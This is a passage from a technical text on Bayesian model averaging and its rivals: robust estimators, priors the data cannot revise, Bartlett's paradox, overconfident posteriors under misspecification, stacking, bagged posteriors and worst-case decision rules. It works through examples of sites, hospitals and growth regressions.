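Sivia writes that his models treat every result on an equal footing, so that "we are not 'throwing out' any points". This correctly describes the procedure, which applies the same formula to all the results and removes none, but it is misleading about the effect on the estimate. At d = 6, the ninth site has about one hundredth of the weight of any other site. Deleting it would change the BMA estimate from 0.007 to 0, which is far less than the standard error of about 0.35. A wholly robust model goes further, since its posterior provably approaches the one the analyst would get by deleting the outliers.

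Unlike deletion, averaging reduces a result's weight gradually. A rule that deletes any result more than three standard errors from the rest would keep a result at 2.9 and delete one at 3.1, whereas the probability of model A falls smoothly from 0.68 to 0.56 between those values. In that range, uncertainty about which model is right also widens the posterior for μ. At d = 3 its standard deviation is 0.38, compared with 0.33 under A alone and 0.35 under B alone, because the models give different estimates of μ.

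Later results can also restore the lost weight. Suppose the ninth site reported 4, which left model A with a probability of 0.07, and eight more sites then report results averaging 2. The other sixteen sites now average 1, and the probability that the ninth shares their mean rises to 0.57. Later results could not restore a result that someone had deleted before the analysis.

The biweight also has both of these advantages. Its weight for the ninth site falls gradually, from 0.73 at d = 2 to 0.08 at d = 4, and the software recomputes it whenever new results arrive. Defenders of averaging are really comparing it with deletion by hand or by a fixed cutoff.

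The case for BMA is stronger when we consider what the analyst can report. At d = 4 its output includes a probability of 0.93 that the ninth site is discordant, given the stated models and priors. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system at a tenth site can use that figure directly. Software can also print the biweight's 0.08, but that number is not a probability. BMA's advantage depends on the analyst publishing the probability, because a reader who sees only the estimate of 0.036 cannot tell that one of the nine sites reported a result four standard errors from the average of the others.

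## Proofs about the prior: what source data cannot teach

The 0.93 probability of discordance at d = 4 concerns only the ninth site, but the analyst needs a prediction for a tenth. If the 4 is a typing error, it is irrelevant to the tenth site. But the ninth site's users may really differ from those at the other eight sites, and the tenth site's users may differ in the same way. In that case the ninth site's result is the best guide to deployment, and the other eight are misleading.

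Model B's calculation is the same whether the ninth result's extra deviation is a measurement error or a real local difference. Retesting the ninth site would help distinguish the two, since a typing error is unlikely to recur. But even repeated retesting there cannot show which sites the tenth resembles.

### A probability that never changes

Let q be the prior probability that the tenth site has the ninth site's true value, and 1 − q the probability that it has μ, the value the other sites share. If the analyst takes the ninth result at face value, the prediction for the tenth site is

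(1 − q) × 0.036 + q × 4.

This gives 0.43 at q = 0.1, 2.0 at q = 0.5 and 3.6 at q = 0.9. A fuller calculation, which allows for the 0.07 probability that the ninth site shares μ, lowers the first two figures to 0.40 and 1.9. The trimmed mean is 0.20 in every case because its formula does not include q.

Updating on the source results with Bayes' theorem does not correct a poor choice of q. The two transfer models are identical for the nine source sites and differ only for the tenth, so the observed results are equally probable under both. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the posterior value of q equals its prior value. With nine hundred source sites, we could estimate the two candidate values more precisely, but q would still not change.

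This is a case of a general result about partially identified models, in which even infinite data would only narrow a quantity down to a set of possible values. Poirier (1998) points out in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that an analyst with a proper prior can always compute a posterior for such a model, but that for some quantities the posterior is the same as the prior.

To see why, let φ stand for everything that determines the distribution of the source data and λ for whatever else the prediction depends on. Once φ is fixed, the data have the same probability for every value of λ. The posterior for λ is therefore

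p(λ | D) = ∫ p(λ | φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) call the prior for φ revisable and the conditional prior p(λ | φ) unrevisable. With more data, p(φ | D) concentrates on the true value φ₀, and the posterior for λ approaches p(λ | φ₀), which the analyst chose before seeing the data. In the example, φ is the source sites' true values, and λ records which of them the tenth site shares. The same algebra applies to any neural network weight that the training data leave undetermined.

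Replacing the likelihood does not avoid the problem. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a similar limiting result for a framework that includes posteriors built from moment conditions, which need no full probability model. Again, the data only locate a region of possible values, and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

An interval can hide this dependence. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that in large samples the Bayesian highest-posterior-density region leaves out part of the estimated set of possible values, whereas a frequentist confidence set extends beyond that set. If q is 0.04, the 95 per cent region for the tenth site's true value surrounds zero and excludes 4, although the source data contain no evidence against 4.

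The problem also affects published work. In a standard model of monetary policy, Giacomini and Kitagawa found that restrictions on the signs of effects do little to narrow the range of answers, so the usual Bayesian conclusions come largely from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks report that estimates of the effects of several treatments with unmeasured confounding can also be highly sensitive to the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa respond by using a set of priors for the unrevisable part. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) instead puts a prior only on what the data can determine and derives a posterior for the whole set of answers compatible with it.

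Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show, however, that data can become informative about an unidentified quantity when the prior links it to an identified one. For instance, an analyst might set q to 0.3 if the ninth site's result is near 4 and to 0.01 if it is near 40, because results as extreme as 40 are usually errors. The data then affect q, but only by selecting among values the analyst set in advance.

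### Apparent evidence for an untestable assumption

Such links can also enter a prior without the analyst noticing. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives an example from an HIV survey of 787 people, of whom 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. Assuming that results are missing at random, meaning that infection has no bearing on whether a result is missing, gives an estimated prevalence of about 7.0 per cent. Without this assumption, the share of infected people among the 36 could be anything from 0 to 1. If the prior for that share is uniform, the data don't change it, and the estimated prevalence is about 9.1 per cent.

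Nobody can test the missing-at-random assumption from these data, yet when Gustafson averaged over the two models, the Bayes factor in its favour was 3.73. With equal prior probabilities, the missing-at-random model gets a weight of 0.79, and the prevalence averaged over both models is about 7.5 per cent.

The weight of 0.79 does not support missing at random, because it comes from the two models' different priors for the share of results that are missing. Gustafson's prior for missing at random treats all shares as equally probable, while the other, which also looks neutral, favours shares near one half. Only 4.6 per cent of the results were missing, which is more probable under the uniform prior. In large samples the Bayes factor in favour of missing at random is 1/[6m(1 − m)], where m is the missing share. It would have been 0.67 if half the results had been missing, and exactly 1 if both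 models had used the same prior for m.

Another of Gustafson's examples closely resembles covariate shift. Researchers sample fixed numbers of people from two groups and estimate the effect of an exposure in each. The average effect in the population is (1 − λ)v₀ + λv₁, where v₀ and v₁ are the effects in the two groups and λ is the share of the population in the second group. Because the researchers chose the sample sizes, the data contain no information about λ. One model sets λ to 0.15 and another leaves it uncertain. Every possible data set has the same probability under both models, so their relative weights stay at the prior odds however much data the researchers collect. The hospital managers have the same problem if they know how the program performs on clear and blurred images but not what share of the tenth hospital's images are blurred.

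Gustafson also measured how much an analyst gains or loses by giving an untestable assumption some prior weight. He drew true parameter values from one prior and let the analyst use another. Assuming unlimited data, he then compared the typical error of the analyst's estimates with that of an analyst who gives the assumption no weight.

| Unknown quantity | Assumption given some weight | Error if it sometimes holds | Error if it never holds |
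|---|---|---|---|
| Infection among people with missing results | Results are missing at random | 16% lower | 12% higher |
| Mix of the two groups | The mix is known, or the effect is the same in both groups | 3.5% lower | 1.9% higher |
| Accuracy of outcome records | The records are perfect | 25% lower | 45% higher |

The stakes are low in the second row because the expected share under the more flexible model was already about 0.18, close to the assumed 0.15. They are much higher in the third row, where the analyst knows only that the records are at least 85 per cent accurate for each outcome and begins with a weight of 0.5 on perfect records. If the records are imperfect, no amount of data can bring that weight below 0.416.

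A prior that the data cannot revise can still be useful. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, studied a randomised trial in which some patients never take the treatment they are assigned and others take it regardless of assignment. The trial cannot show how either group would respond to the opposite choice. With unlimited data, using the prior properly gave the true average effect a probability density typically 15 per cent higher than cutting off the prior at the limits of the possible range. But Gustafson drew the true effects from the same prior that the analyst used, so the gain shows the benefit of a correct prior, and the data cannot show whether the prior is correct.

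### Bartlett's paradox

The prior also matters for questions that the source data can help to answer, such as whether the ninth result is discordant. Few analysts could say why they chose a prior probability of 0.9 for model A rather than 0.99, but moving from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the posterior odds for B at d = 4 from 13.3 to 1.2. Model A then has a posterior probability of 0.45, and the BMA estimate of μ rises from 0.036 to 0.20.

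Suppose the analyst doubts that 10 is large enough for the standard deviation of the extra error in model B and raises it to 100. The estimate then moves from 0.036 to 0.18, towards the suspect result, even though allowing for larger errors seems more cautious.

This happens because a probability density must have a total area of 1. With a standard deviation of 10, model B gives a result of 4 a density of 0.037. Making the distribution ten times as wide cuts its height near the centre to about a tenth, and the density at 4 falls to 0.0040. Model A's density there stays at 0.00031, so the Bayes factor for B drops from 119 to 13, and A's posterior probability rises from 0.07 to 0.41. Model A gives the ninth result full weight, so the estimate rises too.

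| Standard deviation of B's extra error | Bayes factor for B | Probability of A | BMA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 185 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 119 | 0.07 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

This is Bartlett's paradox. As the prior for the extra error becomes completely vague, model B loses all its weight and the estimate returns to 0.44, the plain mean. The factor of √(1 + g) in Steel's regression models arises in the same way. The paradox also explains why an analyst can use a flat prior for μ but not for the extra error. A flat prior has an arbitrary constant, which cancels from the Bayes factor in the case of μ because both models contain μ. The extra error appears only in B, so its constant would remain and make the Bayes factor meaningless.

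More extreme results reduce this sensitivity. At d = 6, the estimate stays below 0.01 whether the analyst raises the prior on A to 0.99 or widens B to 100. But the choice of q matters just as much at d = 6 as at d = 4, and more in absolute terms, because the two candidate values are further apart.

Robust estimators are sensitive to arbitrary choices too. Raising the biweight's constant k from 4.685 to 6 moves its estimate at d = 4 from 0.05 to 0.19, about as much as the changes to the BMA priors did. Most users keep the conventional 4.685, which makes results comparable between studies but gives no reason to think it suits these nine sites.

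In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman prefers one larger model, with an informative prior that pulls estimates towards each other, to averaging over a discrete list. He grants that averaging can be better if every candidate must have a noninformative prior. For the nine sites, the larger model could give each site its own true value, drawn from a common distribution of unknown width. The analyst would then not have to make a sharp choice between A and B. To predict the tenth site, however, the analyst must still assume that its value comes from the same distribution as the other nine, and the source data cannot confirm that.

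### Growth regressions

Economists have examined the effect of the prior in unusual detail because they have many explanations of economic growth and few countries to test them on. Ley and Steel (2008), in *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, used three data sets with 41 to 67 candidate variables and only 72 to 93 observations. They compared only common "vague" priors and concluded that even the choice among these can be "extremely critical".

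With 67 variables, giving all 2⁶⁷ models the same probability implies a strong belief about the number of causes of growth, though it may look neutral. Most of those models contain about half the variables, so the prior mean is 33.5 variables, with a standard deviation of only 4.1. Ley and Steel recommend treating each variable's probability of inclusion as unknown. With a uniform prior for that probability, every number of variables from 0 to 67 is equally likely, and the standard deviation is 19.6.

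The expected number of variables, m, also affects the prior odds. With k candidate variables, each included with fixed probability m/k, each extra variable multiplies a model's prior odds by m/(k − m). For k = 67, this factor is 1 when m is 33.5. When m is 7, a value used in an influential earlier study, the factor is 7/60, so each extra variable makes a model about 8.6 times less probable a priori. For two models that differ by ten variables, changing m from one value to the other changes their prior odds by a factor of about two billion.

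A wide prior for the coefficients adds a further penalty of √(1 + g) for each variable. Two common rules set g to the number of observations or to k². With 90 observations and 67 candidates, these rules give penalties of 9.5 and 67. Multiplying the two kinds of penalty gives the total reduction in a model's odds for each extra variable, before any improvement in fit:

| | g = number of observations | g = k² |
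|---|---|---|
| m = 33.5 | 9.5 | 67 |
| m = 7 | 82 | 574 |

Two very different priors, m = 33.5 with g = k² and m = 7 with g equal to the number of observations, have nearly the same total penalty. An economist who tried only those two would think the results barely depend on the prior. Ley and Steel report that two well-known studies with quite different priors found similar probabilities for the same variables, and that this agreement was "mostly by accident".

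The results also depend on small errors in the data. *Determinants of Economic Growth* (Ciccone and Jarociński, 2010) compared versions 6.1 and 6.2 of the Penn World Table, a standard source of national income estimates. The revised figures for 1960–1996 substantially changed the apparent role of government, international trade, demography and geography. For 1975–1996, many variables that mattered with World Bank income data were irrelevant with the Penn figures.

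Steel's formula for posterior odds shows how a revision can have such an effect. For two models with the same number of variables and equal prior probabilities, the odds are

[(1 + g(1 − R²ᵢ)) / (1 + g(1 − R²ⱼ))]^(−(n − 1)/2),

where R² is the share of the variation in growth that a model explains and n is the number of countries. Take 90 countries and g = 67². If one model explains 72 per cent of the variation and the other 70 per cent, the odds are more than 20 to 1 in favour of the better fit. A revision that reverses this small difference in fit reverses the odds as well.

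Ciccone and Jarociński concluded that income data are too imprecise for analysts who treat all variables alike beforehand. Feldkircher and Zeugner (2011), in *Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants*, replied that much of the instability across data revisions came from a specific way of setting up the averaging, and that comparing the same countries across revisions already reduced it. Rockey and Temple, in *Growth Econometrics for Agnostics and True Believers*, instead proposed limiting how agnostic the prior is. Both pairs of authors accept that the standard set-up can mislead. The dispute is over whether a better prior can fix it, and that prior has to come from knowledge of economics or of how such priors behave.

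### The assumption inside a trimmed mean

The trimmed mean needs no q and no model prior, but an analyst who uses it to predict the tenth site still assumes that this site resembles the majority. At d = 4, BMA would match the trimmed mean's prediction of 0.20 with q at about 0.04, and the plain mean's 0.44 with q at about 0.10.

The implied q also changes with the data. The trimmed mean stays at 0.20 as d grows, so the implied q falls to about 0.03 at d = 6 and to less than 0.001 at d = 100. The analyst is in effect assuming that the further a site lies from the rest, the less likely deployment is to resemble it. This is sensible for typing errors but not for a site whose users really differ, because a large difference is no reason to expect fewer such users elsewhere.

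The analyst can state this assumption in the report next to the trimmed mean, but the estimator has no term for it, so the analyst cannot vary the assumption and recompute the prediction. With q in the formula, this takes one line. Suppose the managers would cancel the deployment if they expected a value above 1. The prediction passes 1 at q = 0.24, so they only need to agree on whether q is above or below 0.24.

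A defender of trimming can fairly object that a made-up q makes a guess look like a calculation. This objection is strong when a report gives the prediction for only one value of q, but much weaker when it gives the full range of predictions, here from 0.036 to 4. An analyst with records of earlier deployments may also be able to estimate q from how often a discordant site was the better guide.

### How many deployment cases it takes

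Cases from the tenth site whose true outcomes are known do change q. Suppose that each source site's result is an average over 100 cases and that the two candidate values are exactly 0 and 4. A standard error of 1 for the average then implies a standard deviation of 10 for a single case. If the tenth site follows the ninth, each labelled case adds an average of 4²/(2 × 10²), or 0.08, to the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, which adds ln 81, or 4.39, to that logarithm. The analyst therefore needs about 4.39/0.08, or 55, labelled cases.

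Allowing for the uncertainty in both candidate values raises the number of cases needed from 55 to about 62. Chance matters more, because even with known values, 55 cases bring q to 0.9 only about half the time, and the analyst needs about 127 to get there 90 per cent of the time. The figure of 55 is for a gap of 4 between the candidates, and it rises to 220 for a gap of 2 and 880 for a gap of 1.

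These numbers are small compared with the 900 cases in the source data. The average of 55 deployment cases has a standard error of 1.35, so on its own it would be a less precise estimate for the tenth site than any single source result is for its own site, but it is precise enough to choose between 0 and 4.

The same calculation is simpler for the hospitals and their X-ray program. The program reads 80 per cent of images correctly at most hospitals and 60 per cent at the ninth. Each misread image at the tenth hospital doubles the odds that the tenth hospital follows the ninth (0.4/0.2), and each correct reading multiplies those odds by 0.75 (0.6/0.8). If the program misreads 17 of 42 images, q rises from 0.1 to 0.92.

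Both calculations assume that the labelled cases are a fair sample of the deployment distribution and that one of the two candidate values is right. If the tenth site's true value were −3, each case would lower the log odds by 0.2 on average. After 55 cases, q would be almost zero, and the analyst would confidently predict 0.036.

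## Proofs about misspecification, and alternatives to a single prior

When the tenth site's true value is −3, BMA converges on 0 because 0 is closer to −3 than the only other candidate, 4. More generally, under misspecification and some regularity conditions, the posterior probability of the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth approaches 1.

Let g be the true density of the data and f the density under a candidate model. The divergence is

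D(g‖f) = ∫ g(x) log[g(x)/f(x)] dx,

which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, for data drawn from g. It is zero if f matches g and positive otherwise. If a model has unknown parameters, f uses the values that make the divergence smallest. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. A single case at the tenth site has a standard deviation of 10, so the divergence is 9/200, or 0.045, for the candidate 0 and 49/200, or 0.245, for the candidate 4. The difference accounts for the average fall of 0.2 per case in the log odds of 4.

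### A blend that beats the winner

The closest single model may predict worse than a mixture of two models. Suppose half the images at the tenth hospital are clear, so the X-ray program reads 70 per cent of all the images there correctly. One of the analyst's two models puts the rate at 80 per cent, as at most hospitals, and the other puts it at 60 per cent, as at the ninth. The divergence from the truth is 0.0282 for the 80 per cent model and 0.0216 for the 60 per cent model. With enough labelled images, BMA therefore gives almost all its weight to the 60 per cent model and predicts a rate ten points too low. An equal mixture of the two would predict the correct rate of 70 per cent.

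*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) explains why BMA does not find this blend. BMA assumes that exactly one model on the list generated all the data, and its weights express only uncertainty about which one. More data remove that uncertainty, and the weights collapse onto one model. The half-and-half blend describes a process that is not on the list, in which a fresh coin toss for each image decides whether the program performs at the higher or the lower rate.

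Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each of the three candidate models uses one circle as the boundary of the class. A majority vote among the models classifies every point correctly. BMA instead puts more weight on the circle with the fewest errors as the training set grows, so its accuracy on test data falls. Minka notes that this would happen even if the error rates were 20 and 19.99 per cent. He was replying to Pedro Domingos, who had found BMA the worst of several combination methods on benchmark data, and he suggested that this kind of mismatch may explain all of Domingos's results. The example proves that the failure is possible, but it does not show how common the failure is in practice, because Minka chose the circles so that voting would be perfect.

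The posterior can fail to converge even to the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated regressions in which the scatter of the data varied but the model assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more variables, even though the data contained no outliers.

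### Confidence without evidence

When two wrong models are almost equally far from the truth, their probabilities can be extreme long before they are reliable. At the tenth hospital, for example, with 1,000 labelled images, the 60 per cent model gets a probability above 0.99 in about 57 per cent of possible samples, and the 80 per cent model does in about 21 per cent. Neither model does in the remaining 22 per cent or so. With 10,000 images, the 80 per cent model, which is further from the truth, still gets a probability above 0.99 in about 6 per cent of samples.

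Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed the limiting case in which two distinct models are equally wrong. They considered a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior odds between the models depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The odds therefore become extreme even though both models are equally wrong. A model's posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of half the number of tosses.

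| Tosses | Chance that both models keep a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

As the sample size grows, each model's posterior probability approaches 1 in half of all data sets. If the first model assumes 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is less wrong than the second, and its posterior probability eventually approaches 1. But with 1,000 tosses, the more wrong model still gets a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of data sets. This happens in more than 1 per cent of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. The problem occurs only when the models err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, the data consistently favoured 0.42.

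Overstating the precision of the data has a similar effect. In another of their examples, a balance has no bias, and the analyst compares a model in which it reads too low with one in which it reads too high. If the assumed measurement error is correct, the posterior probability of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample, so one of the models gets more than 0.95 in 10 per cent of data sets. Yang and Zhu's formula implies that this rises to 58 per cent if the analyst assumes a standard deviation one third of the true value. An analyst who ignores the similarity between images from the same scanner also overstates the precision of the data.

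Yang and Zhu suggest that the effect they describe is likely a major cause of a long-standing puzzle in biology. Bayesian estimates of evolutionary trees often have probabilities so close to 100 per cent that researchers commonly report only those below it. Yet different evolutionary models can produce conflicting trees from the same data, each with near-certain support.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in two published analyses. In one, economists had compared nine versions of a standard model of the US economy and given one a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, in blocks to preserve the order of events. In 35 per cent of the resamples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. In the other study,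 brain scans of 25 people had apparently shown with certainty which region first receives speech. Some resamples gave equally conclusive support to a different region.

They also derived how much the log Bayes factor varies between samples. For two linear regressions that assume the same known error variance σ², when the true variance is σ*², the result is

Var(log B₁₂) = (σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + ½(σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

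Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the best approximations to the true averages that each model can produce. The matrices H₁ and H₂ turn observed outcomes into fitted values, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The Bayes factor is therefore most erratic when the models make very different predictions, are flexible in different ways, and both underestimate the noise.

The first term applies to the choice between 0 and 4 at the tenth site. With 55 labelled cases and a true standard deviation of 10 per case, as the analyst assumes, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 3. If 4 is right, the log Bayes factor averages 4.4, and the evidence favours 0 about 7 per cent of the time. If the true standard deviation is 20 but the analyst still assumes 10, that figure rises to 23 per cent.

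### Stacking and resampling

Stacking chooses weights by how well the blend predicts. For models M₁, …, M_K and observations y₁, …, yₙ, the weights maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1,

where D₋ᵢ is the data without observation i. Leaving out each observation in turn stops a flexible model from gaining weight by fitting the data it must predict. Under regularity conditions, the blend's average score approaches the best that any fixed set of weights could achieve, whether or not any model is true. This assumes that future cases follow the same distribution as the scored ones.

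If the program reads 700 of 1,000 images correctly at the tenth hospital, stacking gives each model a weight of one half and predicts 70 per cent. Across samples of this size, the weight has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. If the observed rate were 85 per cent, the 80 per cent model would get all the weight, because a blend cannot predict a higher rate than the highest of its models.

At the nine sites, stacking also reduces the sensitivity to vague priors that produced Bartlett's paradox. When the ninth site reports 4, stacking with one site left out at a time gives model B all the weight, even if the standard deviation of B's extra error rises from 10 to 1,000. That same change lowered B's posterior probability from 0.93 to 0.13. Stacking also does not use model A's prior probability of 0.9. But the weights depend on only nine scores, and one unusual site can change them substantially.

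Stacking doesn't remove the problem of distribution shift. If the nine source hospitals each supply the same number of images, overall accuracy on those images is about 77.8 per cent, and stacking on them reproduces that figure whatever the tenth hospital is like. Transfer models that differ only on the tenth hospital have identical scores, so the weights between them are arbitrary. The weights also aren't probabilities, so managers can't read them as the chance that the tenth hospital resembles the ninth.

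*Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) compares BMA and stacking as answers to different decision problems. Gelman (2024), in a blog post also called *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, judges from experience that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than BMA for discrete lists of models. He notes that no theory yet reconciles this with the success of ordinary Bayesian methods for continuous parameters.

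A different remedy keeps posterior probabilities but averages them over resampled data. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, call it BayesBag. The analyst draws B new data sets, each by sampling the original observations with replacement, and computes

p_bag(Mₖ | D) = (1/B) Σ_b p(Mₖ | D_b).

If small changes in the data would reverse the choice of model, some resamples support one model and some the other, so the average stays moderate. In large samples of fair-coin tosses, the averaged probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is therefore below 0.01 or above 0.99 in about 2 per cent of data sets. With a million tosses, the ordinary posterior probability is that extreme in more than 99 per cent of data sets.

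The next table gives each method's prediction when the program has correctly read exactly 70 per cent of the tenth hospital's labelled images. The list again contains only rates of 60 and 80 per cent, with equal prior probabilities.

| Labelled images | BMA | BayesBag | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 69.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 66.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 61.4% | 70% |

BayesBag delays convergence to the closest single model but does not prevent it. Its main benefit is making separate studies less likely to contradict each other. Huggins and Miller's companion paper, *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023), formalizes this for parameter estimates with a lower bound on the probability that intervals from two independent data sets overlap, and finds that bagged intervals typically satisfy it.

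Bagging requires B posterior calculations instead of one, although they can run in parallel. Ordinary resampling destroys the order of a time series, so such data need another scheme, such as resampling in blocks. With few sites, part of the apparent caution of bagging comes from returning to the prior. A resample of nine sites omits the ninth about 35 per cent of the time, and models A and B then keep their prior probabilities. The bagged probability of A is therefore at least 0.31 when the ninth site reports 4, compared with 0.07 from the full data.

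### Sets of priors

Analysts who can't justify one model prior can use a set of them. In credal model averaging, the analyst chooses a set Γ of priors, updates each by Bayes' theorem, and reports the range of predictions from

min over π in Γ of Σₖ E(y | D, Mₖ) p_π(Mₖ | D)

to the corresponding maximum. At the nine sites, let the prior probability of model A be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99. The estimate of μ then runs from 0.009 to 0.20 when the ninth site reports 4. When it reports 6, every prior in the range gives about 0.007. The width of the range thus tells the reader whether the evidence has overwhelmed the choice of prior.

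Giacomini and Kitagawa use a set of priors for the part of a prior that data cannot revise, and more source data do not narrow the resulting range of predictions. With q between 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the prediction for the tenth site runs from 0.40 to 1.9. The analyst cannot express complete ignorance by allowing every prior, because a model with a prior probability of 0 or 1 keeps that probability whatever the data, so the range would always include each model's own prediction. The analyst must choose limits for the set, and a reader may dispute those limits as easily as a single prior.

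A range may also fail to settle a decision. The managers who would cancel above a predicted value of 1 get no answer from a range of 0.40 to 1.9. The gamma-minimax rule supplies one by choosing the decision rule δ that minimises

max over π in Γ of E_π[L(θ, δ)],

the largest expected loss under any prior in the set. Suppose the two possible values for the tenth site are 0.036 and 4, the loss is squared error, and q lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The gamma-minimax prediction is then 1.2, which is what an ordinary Bayesian with q = 0.3 would predict. If the set includes q = 0.5, the prediction is 2.0, midway between the two values.

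The rule guarantees the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set, if the set contains a suitable prior. Its predictions are less accurate when the worst case does not occur. In this example the rule uses only the value of q closest to one half, where prediction is hardest, and would give the same answer even if the analyst thought 0.1 far more plausible than 0.3. Managers who applied their threshold to the prediction of 1.2 would cancel, although going ahead is better for any q below 0.24.

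### Worst cases when the likelihood is wrong

If Γ contains every possible prior, gamma-minimax becomes Abraham Wald's classical minimax rule, the basis of much non-Bayesian statistics. This rule still assumes that the likelihood is correct. Adusumilli (2026) drops that assumption in *You've Got to Be Efficient*. His example is a regulator who must decide about a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The regulator has no basis for choosing a prior or for judging how representative Pennsylvania is. A more flexible model of the trial data would not help, because the uncertainty is about how those data relate to the national effect.

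Adusumilli pairs the usual likelihood with every prior, then adds every joint distribution of parameter and data within a fixed KL divergence of that set. The regulator chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the enlarged set. Adusumilli shows that this amounts to choosing δ to minimise

max over π of ∫ E[exp(l(θ, δ)/λ) | θ] dπ(θ),

where l is the loss, the expectation uses the original likelihood, and a smaller λ means more concern about misspecification. Protection against a wrong likelihood therefore amounts to exaggerating large losses. With λ = 1, losses of 1 and 4 become 2.7 and 55.

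His main result is that the regulator should do nothing different. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate is optimal for every fixed λ, and the regulator should approve the drug if the estimated effect is positive. Adusumilli attributes this to symmetry. The set allows errors equally in all directions, and the loss is the same for overestimates and underestimates, so moving away from the efficient estimate makes the worst case worse. If the loss is larger for overestimates, the best estimate can depend on λ.

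The theorem assumes a smooth likelihood for independent observations and, for estimation, a bounded loss. It guarantees that no other rule has a smaller worst case over the set in large samples, but the optimal rule's error may still be large. Suppose the drug helps 60 per cent of patients in Pennsylvania and 50 per cent nationally. The KL divergence is 0.020 per patient, or 2 for a trial of 100 patients and 201 for a trial of 10,000. Since Adusumilli measures divergence over the whole data set and holds λ fixed as the trial grows, a constant difference between populations eventually lies far outside any set of fixed radius, and the estimate settles at 60 per cent instead of the national 50.

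The result also does not justify using the plain mean when some data may be bad. If 1 per cent of observations from a standard normal distribution come instead from ten standard deviations away, the KL divergence is about 0.44 per observation. At one hundred standard deviations it is about 50, so a limit on KL divergence excludes the distant outliers that Huber's theory allows. Adusumilli considers total variation, a distance that would allow them, but rejects it because the worst-case risk becomes infinite for an unbounded loss.

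He also considers a regulator with two candidate likelihoods, p₁ and p₂, each of which may be wrong. If the true distribution must lie within a stated divergence of both, the optimal decision uses a likelihood proportional to p₁^α p₂^(1−α). The weight α depends on how much the regulator trusts p₁ relative to p₂, not on how well each fits the data. BMA would add the two densities instead of multiplying them. For two normal distributions with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1, multiplying with equal weights gives a single normal distribution centred on 2, whereas adding gives two peaks.

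Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, let the researcher trust some parts of a model more than others. In their example, two teams run a trial, and the researcher has confidence only in the first. Their criterion evaluates an estimator by

sup over θ and P of {E_P[L] − λ KL(P‖Q_θ)},

where Q_θ is the distribution that the model implies. The true distribution P may differ from Q_θ at a cost set by λ, but it must satisfy the conditions that the researcher trusts, such as the first team's average results being correct.

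They obtain a lower bound on large-sample risk and construct estimators that reach it. With squared error, if the researcher trusts nothing in particular, or only the averages of certain quantities, the maximum likelihood estimate from the pooled data is again optimal. If the researcher also trusts how those averages vary from sample to sample, the best estimate adjusts the pooled one by a fixed multiple of its discrepancy from the trusted conditions. Trusting further features of the averages' distribution does not improve the estimate further. The results require a convex loss, a smooth model and a target that remains well defined when the model is wrong, such as a causal effect in a stated population rather than a parameter that has meaning only inside the model.

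The multiple depends on λ, which the researcher may not know how to set. Andrews and colleagues therefore looked for rules that do reasonably well for many values of λ. Let X be the pooled estimate, T the estimate from the trusted conditions and Z = T − X. One rule leaves X alone if |Z| is below a cutoff τ, and otherwise moves it towards T until the distance between them is τ. Another uses

X + Z × Z²/(Z² + τ).

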